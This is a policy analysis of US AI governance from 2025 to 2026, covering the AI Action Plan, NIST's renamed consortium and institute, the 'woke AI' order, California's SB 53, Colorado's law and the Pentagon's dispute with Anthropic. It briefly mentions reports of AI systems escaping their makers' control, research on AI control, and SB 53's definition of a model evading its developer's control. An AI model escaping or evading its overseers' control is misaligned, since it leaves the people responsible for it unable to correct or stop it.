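The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* even puts the two instructions in different parts. The instruction to delete is in the part on innovation, under a heading about free speech and American values. The instruction to test for dangerous capabilities is in the part on diplomacy and security, under a heading about putting the government "at the Forefront of Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models". The next heading is "Invest in Biosecurity". Biden's order had also covered bias and weapons in different sections, but it presented both as risks of AI, while Trump's plan treats fairness as a question about speech.

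Cybersecurity Dive explains the testing provision as a response to warnings that frontier models could enable new kinds of cyberattack or help people build weapons of mass destruction. The institute was to evaluate those risks with the developers, and NIST and other agencies were to prioritize recruiting people who could do the work. The provision came five months after reports that the institute was about to lose most of its staff.

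The plan also went further into the alignment camp's territory than Lutnick had. It includes a passage conceding that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. The White House proposed a research programme on three subjects:

- interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer;
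- control systems for AI;
- robustness against people who deliberately try to make a model fail.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, would lead it with the institute and the National Science Foundation. The stated reason was that commanders cannot rely on a system in a fight if nobody can predict what it will do. That concern is quite different from the fear that the system might turn on everyone, but a researcher would do much of the same work for either reason. This is close to what Stix and Maas had meant by an incompletely theorised agreement, except that the alignment camp's partner was now the Pentagon instead of the fairness researchers.

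LawAI, which studies the law of advanced AI, welcomed the plan's research programme and its attention to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It thought that giving the government enough expertise and authority to guard against such weapons "should be a bipartisan priority". LawAI wanted catastrophic risk taken seriously and had good reason to be pleased. But the plan only made recommendations and did not include a budget for the US institute.

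The plan called for NIST to publish resources to help agencies evaluate AI systems "for compliance with existing law", which includes the Civil Rights Act of 1964. An agency could in principle use these resources to check its own software for discrimination. The White House did not mention that use, and on the same day Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal contracts, which may have discouraged officials from trying it.

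The White House also gave the institute the new task of testing frontier models from China for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". This seems reasonable, since people around the world use Chinese models and may not know what the models leave out. But it requires American officials to decide what an undistorted answer about Taiwan, for example, would look like. Cruz had objected to work on bias because officials would have to make this same sort of judgement.

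### The consortium returns without "safety"

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. More than 280 organisations had belonged to the old consortium. Officials said some of the previous work would continue but that the emphasis would be on measurement, innovation and adoption. They cited the Action Plan as one of their reasons.

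They announced six task groups, four of which cover draft standards for testing, evaluation methods, templates for documenting data and models, and tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts.

One is the Chemical and Biological Security Task Group, which NIST said it was "restarting". The group had existed in the old consortium, so work on one of the subjects that Lutnick had called a priority in June 2025 had stopped at some point and was only now about to resume. The institute may have kept testing for these dangers on its own, but for a while biologists at universities and companies had no task group through which to share knowledge that a small government office lacks.

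The other is called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, or BENGAL. NIST runs it with IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, and its subjects include misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. Ten months earlier the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its risk framework, but the term was apparently still acceptable in work meant to protect intelligence analysts from false information. The word "bias" also remained, in the group's name, although NIST's description of the group does not mention race, sex or discrimination.

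The list of expertise that NIST wants from members shows how much of the old vocabulary disappeared in the end. It had 17 entries in 2023. The version that NIST updated on 20 October 2026 has 11. Besides "safety", "responsible" and "fairness", officials had dropped:

- "Trustworthy AI";
- "AI Red Teaming";
- "Human-AI Teaming and Interaction";
- "Socio-technical methodologies", which study a system together with the people who use it.

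They added one entry, on security vulnerabilities, and kept interpretability, governance and testing methods. The strangest removal was red-teaming, because the administration wanted more testing of dangerous capabilities and red-teaming is one of the main ways to do it. Biden's order had defined red-teaming to include the search for "discriminatory outputs", which may have made the term suspect, or they may have thought the entry on vulnerabilities covered it.

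In the October version, officials also replaced "AI" with "super intelligence", the president's preferred term, so members can now offer expertise in "Super Intelligence Metrology". The federal measurement agency now uses the term for any AI, which makes it nearly useless for describing the particular danger the alignment camp had in mind.

A smaller edit may matter more in practice. In 2023 NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", but the corresponding sentence of the 2026 text omits those words. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the amended agreement also limits what members may tell the public about the consortium to a few set sentences, and an organisation must send NIST the draft of any opinion article for clearance before publishing it. The set sentences refer to "innovative and secure" AI, whereas the 2023 notice referred to trustworthy AI and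 its responsible use. Agencies often control how partners use their name, mostly to stop companies from advertising a government endorsement, but a university that thought the government had abandoned work on discrimination would now find it harder to say so as a member.

### After Mythos

In spring 2026, before the consortium had resumed work, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In early June, Trump set up the voluntary scheme for examining models before their wider release.

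The scheme's timing and its limit to cyber capabilities suggest that it was a response to one alarming model, Mythos. If officials had come to accept the general case for worrying about catastrophic risk, they would probably have included biological weapons, which were already on Lutnick's list and are at least as dangerous as hacking.

Despite the new interest in testing, the National Security Agency, not the institute, decides which models the scheme covers. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, a technology news site, says the institute has a part in the testing. It also reports that around April Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the institute: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

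The institute could not keep a director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, says the administration hired one in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. The institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In 2024, before any model had Mythos's abilities, the sponsors of a House bill proposed the same sum for the first year of a similar centre. OpenAI, whose products the institute tests, has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

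By October the institute had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name dropped "AI", as an earlier change had dropped "safety". That month, Reuters reported a plan to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, citing two former officials who said people at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

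Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such a role. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. It would benefit from both, since it has $10 million and no permanent director.

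The critics' worry about suppressed findings is hard to check because the institute has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking about the halt in August, two months before the reported move. The move therefore cannot have caused it, though Kratsios and Cairncross may already have been helping to run the institute by then. Companies and the NSA can still learn from secret tests, but outside scientists cannot check the methods and the public cannot tell whether a model passed.

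In September, after a series of reports about AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Lutnick's list had left out loss of control, and Trump's first response to the problem relied on the companies rather than the institute. The administration has not explained how it will monitor what the companies do.

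For now, a Commerce secretary can rename the institute or change its priorities with a press release. A law could settle what the institute must test and whom it answers to. The Senate's attempt to pass one lapsed in January 2025, and in June 2026 the Republican-led House Science Committee (2026) drafted text for a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST.

The table compares what the institute and its consortium were supposed to do under Biden with their position in November 2026. Some tasks addressed both AI bias and catastrophic risk, and some addressed neither.

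| Task | Concern | Under Biden | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for hacking ability | Catastrophic risk | Part of the founding remit on "dangerous capabilities" | Kept, and the sole subject of the pre-release scheme |
| Testing for help with biological and chemical weapons | Catastrophic risk | Part of the same remit, with a consortium task group | Kept as a priority; task group stopped, then restarted in 2026 |
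| Research on keeping AI under human control | Catastrophic risk | Covered in general terms | Missing from Lutnick's list, but backed in the Action Plan |
| Guidance for regulators on algorithmic discrimination | Fairness | Part of the founding remit | Missing from Lutnick's list and the Action Plan |
| Finding and correcting discriminatory behaviour in models | Fairness | NIST strongly encouraged it among consortium members | Dropped in March 2025 |
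| Red-teaming | Both | On the consortium's list of expertise | Off the list; security vulnerabilities added |
| Watermarks and other checks on AI-made content | Neither | Part of the founding remit | No consortium task group |
| Testing Chinese models for political slant | Neither | No such task | Added in July 2025 |
| Opposing foreign rules on American AI | Neither | No such task | Added in June 2025 |

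## The "woke AI" charge against companies and state laws

On 23 July 2025, the day the White House published its Action Plan, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covered chatbots that federal agencies buy. "Woke AI" is a hostile label for AI systems or rules said to impose left-wing views, especially about race and sex. Three months after the order, Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, used the label against Anthropic, a company that had supported a California law on catastrophic risk. In February 2026 Trump called Anthropic "woke" because it would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

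### The rules for government chatbots

The word "woke" appears only in the order's title. In the text, printed in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), Trump objected to DEI, which he called "an existential threat to reliable AI". He did not define DEI exactly, but he wrote that in AI it includes:

- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex;
- manipulating how people of different races or sexes appear in a model's outputs;
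- incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism;
- discriminating by race or sex.

Hardly anyone would defend distorting facts or discriminating by race, but the order's language about concepts is harder to interpret. If a student asks a chatbot why Black families in Chicago own less property than white families, the answer may refer to systemic racism. The order leaves unclear whether the chatbot's model has then "incorporated" the concept or has just reported what many historians think.

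Trump gave three examples without naming the companies. The first was the Gemini episode. In the second, a model refused to generate pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but generated them for people of other races. In the third, a model responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. All three examples involve chatbots and image generators, not hiring or lending software.

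The order allows agencies to buy a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, only if it follows two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". This principle also bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

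That exception makes the neutrality principle much milder than it sounds. Trump told the budget office to avoid being too prescriptive and to let companies comply by disclosure, for example by showing an agency the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. A company whose chatbot leaned left could apparently satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing the bias, as long as the chatbot got its facts right.

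The budget office had 120 days to turn this into guidance and was about three weeks late. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, its director, Vought (2025), told agencies to write the two principles into every new LLM contract and, where practicable, into existing ones. Agencies must ask each vendor for at least four things: its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, help materials for users, and a way for users to complain about answers that break the principles.

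An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for:

- the system prompt, and a description of what the vendor's safety filters block;
- the results of tests for bias, such as pairs of matching questions on political topics;
- details of any training that took place outside the United States;
- any changes the company made to comply with rules from a government other than the federal one.

The last of these might require a company to tell a federal customer that it had adjusted a model to meet Colorado or European Union requirements.

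Vought told agencies to make the requirements "material" to payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under Trump's order, the vendor must then pay for the system's removal. The guidance is not mandatory for national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply it to them. It expires after two years, in December 2027, unless the budget office extends it.

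Vought's memo does not mention DEI, race or sex, and even leaves "such as DEI" out of its statement of the neutrality principle. Read on its own, it looks like a fairly ordinary set of purchasing rules about accuracy and political balance, with companies supplying much of the evidence themselves. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo in March for letting vendors evaluate their own models and giving existing contracts little scrutiny.

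### The argument over the order

The administration's case starts from Americans' growing use of AI to learn things. Trump argued that if a company builds a social agenda into a model, its answers become less accurate, and users may not notice. He conceded that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" what private companies sell to the public, but he thought federal agencies, as customers, had an obligation not to buy products that sacrificed truth to ideology. He spoke more bluntly at the signing, saying Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

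The argument about the government as a customer is strong, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group and a fierce critic of the order, conceded part of it. The EFF accepted that the First Amendment lets the government choose to buy only services that reflect its own viewpoints, but objected to using contracts to change what everyone else gets. A company is unlikely to train one model for the government and another for the public if it can avoid the expense, so a change it makes to win a federal contract may end up in the product that a landlord or a hospital uses.

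EFF also disputed the idea that reducing racial bias makes a model less truthful. It pointed out that more than 90 percent of AI-generated pictures of judges showed men, although 34 percent of real judges are women. Correcting this makes the pictures more accurate. Gemini's pictures of Black Nazi soldiers, however, were inaccurate because of a correction for bias. Trump's truth-seeking principle, read literally, would require developers to fix both problems.

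*Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025), from the Washington think tank Brookings, focused on how vague the idea of ideological bias is. If developers cannot tell what counts as bias, officials can decide case by case, and companies will guess at what the president wants. The article's best example came from Missouri, where Attorney General Andrew Bailey wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump last of the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey treated the ranking as a disregard for "objective historical facts", although such a ranking is largely a matter of opinion. Brookings thought compliance costs would fall hardest on small developers, who cannot afford the lawyers that Google can.

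Both groups wrote before the guidance existed, and it addressed some of their fears. Much of the paperwork Vought requires as a minimum is already published by large developers, so the expense should be modest for most of them. But the vagueness remains, because a contracting official must decide whether an answer about a subject like immigration was neutral, and can end a contract if it wasn't.

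### From chatbots to catastrophic risk

An agency could refuse to buy a chatbot that gave left-wing answers and still worry about bioweapons. A critic who also wanted to call work on catastrophic risk "woke" needed an argument that it had the same purpose as work on AI bias. Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* provides an unusually complete version of that argument from the political right.

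The essay starts with the researchers who left OpenAI in 2021 and founded Anthropic because, they said, powerful AI was dangerous. According to the essay, nobody can measure the company's supposed protections against runaway AI, but anyone who questions climate policy, transgender rights or the integrity of elections soon runs into its content filters. The essay concludes that the filters are the real product and that catastrophic risk is an excuse for them. It adds that Anthropic trains its models on a written "constitution" that nobody voted on, drafted by people from what it calls a "progressive monoculture".

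Dossier also argues that the extreme demand to halt AI altogether makes it seem moderate for companies to control what a chatbot can say. It says the word "safety" is now used the way "misinformation" was during the pandemic, since nobody wants to be against safety. The essay predicts that the worst is still to come, because the companies are restraining themselves while Trump is president. Under a Democrat, it says, they would quietly widen the definition of harmful content until they were enforcing left-wing opinion, while their lobbyists secured a government-approved oligopoly that shut out any rival with different values.

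This argument is stronger than Cruz's because it includes a mechanism and acknowledges that some people in the field sincerely fear superintelligence. The essay is also right that a private company writes the document that shapes how its chatbot handles abortion or immigration, and that the public has no vote on it. But the claim that nobody can measure the other protections is wrong, because in May 2024 the UK institute published tests of how easily people could get round models' safeguards. The essay also uses what chatbots refuse to discuss as evidence of what the safety movement wants, but the laws the movement has supported would be better evidence.

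The White House took up a similar argument in October 2025. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, had published a talk describing advanced AI as "a real and mysterious creature" and urging companies to be open about what they were building. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* on 14 October. He said the company was chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. His complaint did not mention race or sex, and Cruz had made the same one about large AI companies the year before.

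Sacks made the other half of the charge about six days later, after Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, Sacks answered that the real issue was "Anthropic's agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states like California. 404 Media took this to refer to Anthropic's opposition to a proposal in Congress to stop states regulating AI for ten years, and its support for SB 53, a California law enacted three weeks earlier.

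### SB 53, clause by clause

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the law's full text. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

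A biased hiring program could not qualify under this definition, no matter how many people it rejected. A frontier model here is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and a "large" developer has annual revenue above $500 million.

| Part of SB 53 | What it requires | Fairness duty on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, protect model weights and respond to incidents, and then follow what they published | None |
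| Report on each new model | All frontier developers describe its languages, uses and restrictions; large ones add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | None |
| Internal use | Large developers send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of models they use themselves | None |
| False statements | Developers must not mislead people about catastrophic risk or how they manage it | None |
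| Incidents | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | None |
| Whistleblowers | Developers must not punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law | None |
| Penalties | Large developers can pay up to $1 million for each violation, and only the attorney general can sue | None |
| CalCompute | A state consortium plans a public computing cluster for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" | None; the work falls on the state |

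The words "bias", "discrimination", "race" and "sex" do not appear in SB 53. "Equity" appears twice, both times in its financial sense, in clauses under which a fall in a company's share value does not count as damage to property.

The plan for CalCompute comes closest to a fairness provision. It refers to "equitable innovation" through wider access to computing power and to "equitable pathways" for workers, and it lists "ethicists" as one example of who could fill three of the consortium's 14 seats. The plan sets no rules for how companies train or test models, although a determined critic could call its language woke. It takes effect only if the state funds it.

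SB 53 does not regulate what chatbots say about politics, so if Sacks meant that the law would make them more left-wing, he was wrong. A company could build a model with strongly conservative opinions, publish its plan for preventing bioweapons and cyberattacks, and comply fully.

Sacks's charge can be read more charitably. He complained of "Woke AI *and other* AI regulations", and Anthropic had helped to defeat a moratorium that would have blocked state AI laws of every kind, including Colorado's law on discrimination. Defending states' right to regulate AI also protects fairness laws, whether or not that is the aim. On this reading, Sacks had a point about the effect of Anthropic's position, but he offered no evidence of an "agenda", and the one state law that 404 Media connects with Anthropic's support has no fairness provisions.

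The accusation of regulatory capture doesn't fit SB 53 well either. A law written to keep out start-ups would normally apply to them, but this one puts its heaviest duties on companies like Anthropic. 404 Media, which had no sympathy for Clark's "self-serving sci-fi speculation", accepted that frightening talk can make AI companies look more powerful and give them influence over regulation. It added that working for the president gave Sacks and Musk a better way to shape the rules for their own companies and investments.

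### Amodei's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on 21 October without naming Sacks. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) began with how much the company and the administration agreed on. Anthropic had praised the Action Plan, offered its models to federal agencies for $1, and won a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Amodei wrote that Anthropic preferred a single national standard to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

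On regulatory capture, he pointed to the $500 million threshold. Anthropic had proposed an early version of it to protect start-ups. He slightly overstated the exemption when he said SB 53 exempts every company below that threshold. Smaller developers must still publish a basic report on each new frontier model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements. But few start-ups can afford to train a frontier model, so the practical difference is small.

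On political bias, he cited a January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Anthropic's main model less biased than most competitors' models. In a Stanford study, users perceived many other companies' models as more biased. He also conceded that no model is balanced in every reply and that anyone can make a model look slanted by picking out certain answers.

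Amodei defended the company's chatbot, Claude, against the charge of being woke and SB 53 against the charge of hurting start-ups. He did not say that SB 53 has nothing to do with bias, which would have been the simplest reply. Perhaps he thought it unwise to accuse the president's adviser of misdescribing a statute. But a reader of his statement could easily have concluded that the political slant of Claude's answers mattered to whether California should require plans for preventing catastrophes.

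### Colorado's law and the order against state laws

Sacks's phrase better fits Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which banned "algorithmic discrimination" and which News From The States called the first of its kind. According to Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025), the act required disclosures and limits where companies used AI in "high risk" situations that could lead to discrimination. It did not deal with bioweapons or loss of control. California and Colorado had therefore already addressed the two concerns in separate laws, one in each state.

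On 11 December 2025, the same day as Vought's guidance, Trump signed an order against state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He complained that 50 sets of rules were hard for companies to follow, that some states were regulating beyond their borders, and that state laws increasingly required companies "to embed ideological bias within models". His only example was Colorado's law, which he wrote might force a model "to produce false results" to avoid treating or affecting protected groups differently.

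Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the original Colorado law required measures against discrimination but did not expressly require ideological bias. Trump's argument doesn't depend on the law using those words, though. Suppose a bank's software predicts accurately who will repay a loan, and one group repays less often because its members are poorer. If the bank has to approve both groups at the same rate, it must override some accurate predictions. If the software instead underrates one group because its records are incomplete, the bank would discover the mistake by checking for unequal results, and correcting it would make the predictions better. Both situations occur, but Trump's order accounts for only the first.

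The order does not name California or SB 53, and it does not mention catastrophic risk. It could still reach SB 53, because SB 53 works mainly through disclosure. Trump gave the Commerce secretary 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, which had to include at least two kinds:

- laws that require AI models to alter their "truthful outputs", the complaint about Colorado;
- laws that may force developers to disclose or report information in a way that violates the Constitution, above all the First Amendment.

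Different agencies then had to handle the two kinds of state law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would explain when its statute overrides state laws on AI outputs. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. A new Justice Department task force could sue over either kind of law, and states with laws on the Commerce Department's list would lose access to some federal broadband money.

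Trump thus criticized a fairness law as ideological and left catastrophic-risk laws open to a different objection, that compelled reporting may be burdensome or unconstitutional. He also directed his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state ones, but to leave alone state laws on child safety, data centres and a state's own use of AI. He did not list catastrophic risk among these exceptions, though he left room to add others. California's legislators had prepared for part of this by allowing the state to let developers follow a federal rule on reporting incidents instead of the state's own, if the federal rule is at least as strict.

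Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, was an awkward opponent for the White House because he had initially supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws and still wanted a national framework. Axios reported that he hoped the state could get its law right with a new bill in 2026. The legislature had already delayed the law's start to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued over the law in April.

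On 14 May 2026 Colorado repealed the law and replaced it with SB 26-189, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). One of the new act's most important obligations is "meaningful human review" of decisions.

The FTC's statement was due in March and came out as a proposal on 1 July, seven weeks after the repeal. It applies the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices to AI companies that steer their models towards undisclosed aims, including ideological ones, when users expect something else. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) traces it directly to Trump's December order. The FTC (2026) announcement still used Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as its example. It argued that federal law "impliedly"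 overrides such a law, meaning that the two conflict even though Congress never said which takes precedence.

The proposal goes well beyond Colorado, and also beyond the July 2025 order. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported that companies could break the law by training chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups. Trump had limited the July order to government purchases and said the government should hesitate to regulate the private market. A year later, his administration proposed applying much the same standard to products sold to the public.

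The FTC's concern about secrecy is reasonable, since customers who pay for accurate answers can fairly complain if the company secretly slants them. But somebody has to decide which answers are slanted. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argued that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth" and asked the agency to go back to protecting consumers.

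Colorado published draft rules for its new law on 6 October and held a hearing on them on 26 October. The attorney general's office kept the January date but said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months after the final rules, or a binding grace period, and complained that the state had not estimated compliance costs. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended because of xAI's case. The Chamber's complaints are ordinary regulatory objections about cost and timing, and it credited the state with constructive changes to an earlier draft.

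### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The next dispute was over the agreement that Amodei had cited as proof of good relations. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a new AI strategy for the military. He said the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars", and that its AI "will not be woke". The department wanted its suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models.

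Anthropic refused to drop its bans on the military using Claude for mass surveillance of people inside the United States or to run fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible. Defense officials replied that they had no plans to do either, but they objected to a supplier deciding what the armed forces could do within the law.

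That objection deserves more weight than the insults that came with it. Elected governments do not normally let a contractor veto military decisions, and a general who relies on a system needs to know it will work. But a company can usually refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and the government can buy from someone else.

On 27 February 2026, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on Truth Social and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a measure meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. He accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a movement that many people in the alignment camp belong to.

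By then the label had lost most of its connection with race and sex. Neither of Anthropic's restrictions concerned diversity. Many conservatives also distrust government surveillance, and the limit on autonomous weapons was much closer to the alignment camp's concern with keeping humans in control. The administration used laws on the security of government supplies rather than the "woke AI" order, under which an agency would have had to identify a biased answer and give the company time to correct it.

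Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's instruction to the agencies and Hegseth's designation. She found that the government had probably punished the company for publicly criticising it, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation the department had made under a different statute. It judged that the harm of forcing the military to keep an unwanted supplier during a conflict outweighed Anthropic's financial losses. Neither court had to decide whether the company was "woke". Both rulings were provisional, and together they left Anthropic able to work for other federal agencies but shut out of defence contracts.

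## Did the link with fairness cause the losses?

According to the association explanation, catastrophic-risk work lost political support because of its link with fairness work. This is plausible because Cruz had put extinction in the same sentence as bias and climate change, and NIST later struck both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with researchers. But the Republicans who attacked both concerns also disliked regulation and worried about losing to China, so they might have cut the work on catastrophic risk even if it had never been linked with fairness.

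The weak version of the claim is that the link gave opponents an extra argument and perhaps a few extra votes, which is almost certainly true but not very informative. The strong version, which leads to fairly definite predictions, is that work on catastrophic risk would have kept most of its support if its advocates had left fairness out.

### Predictions and rival explanations

If the strong version of the claim is right, we should expect measures against catastrophic risk to do better when they have no fairness content. We should also expect support to return once a government drops the fairness part, and officials who cut safety work to give fairness as a reason.

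The reasons politicians give are the weakest of this evidence, since they may call a rule woke because their audience likes to hear it. It would be stronger evidence if support returned after the link with fairness was dropped. But a bad reputation can outlast its cause, so a slow recovery would not by itself rule out the link as the cause of the losses.

The main rival explanation is that the administration and its allies in the technology industry opposed nearly all regulation of AI. According to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026), David Sacks helped build Trump's original AI policy on moving fast, removing regulatory barriers and treating China, rather than catastrophic risk, as the overriding threat. If this caused the losses, opposition to a measure should depend on how much it costs AI companies, whatever its subject.

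If competition with China caused the losses, the pattern should be similar, except that measures aimed at Chinese models or at protecting American secrets should do well. This explanation is hard to separate from the commercial one in practice, because anyone who dislikes a rule for commercial reasons can say that it helps China.

Another possible cause of the losses is hostility to anything Biden did. That would explain why Trump cancelled even Biden's instruction to speed up visas for foreign AI researchers. But it should have had much less effect on state laws, or on proposals made after Biden left office.

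Distrust of the people who paid for research on catastrophic risk is older than most of the talk about woke AI. On 14 December 2023, six weeks after Harris announced the US institute, leaders of the House science committee wrote to the director of NIST about it. Three Republicans (Frank Lucas, Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte) and three Democrats (Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Valerie Foushee) signed the letter, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023).

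*Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023), an article on the small news site DailyAI, connected the letter with the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had helped to shape Biden's order and has ties to technology billionaires sympathetic to effective altruism. According to the article, the committee worried about how research from groups like RAND might influence NIST's work.

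Three Democrats signed the letter, and dislike of fairness work can hardly explain why. The letter suggests that the alignment camp had its own reputation problem, which some Republicans later used. Cruz's 2024 request for an investigation of the Centre for the Governance of AI was mainly about outsiders with influence at NIST, and in 2026 Hegseth mocked effective altruism by name. A fairness researcher could reasonably say that the alignment camp brought a liability to the alliance too.

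### California's SB 1047

California provides a test that involves neither Biden nor Trump. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. According to Fortune (2024), the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required their developers to run safety tests and take steps to limit any risks they found. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds that developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off models under their direct control. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

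Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The bill was about preventing catastrophes, so it should have had a relatively easy time if the link with fairness caused the losses.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting (quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). He objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, questioned whether a threshold for regulation should depend on a model's cost and the number of computations used to develop it. He thought that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

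Newsom also complained, as quoted in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would have applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions.

Critical decisions are the main subject of fairness rules such as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Newsom wanted a bill that paid more attention to the kind of setting where discrimination occurs, though he did not ask for one about discrimination itself. If he meant what he wrote, the bill's narrow focus on catastrophe counted against it, which is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if the link with fairness caused the losses.

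Some people doubted that Newsom's stated reason for the veto was sincere. The technology industry had worked hard to defeat the bill. One of the bill's best-known opponents was Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher whose start-up had raised $230 million. Li had argued in Fortune that the bill would harm American innovation, and after the veto Newsom asked her to lead a group that would propose new safeguards. Li may well have been right about the bill, but Newsom's choice of her fits a veto based on industry influence better than one based on fairness.

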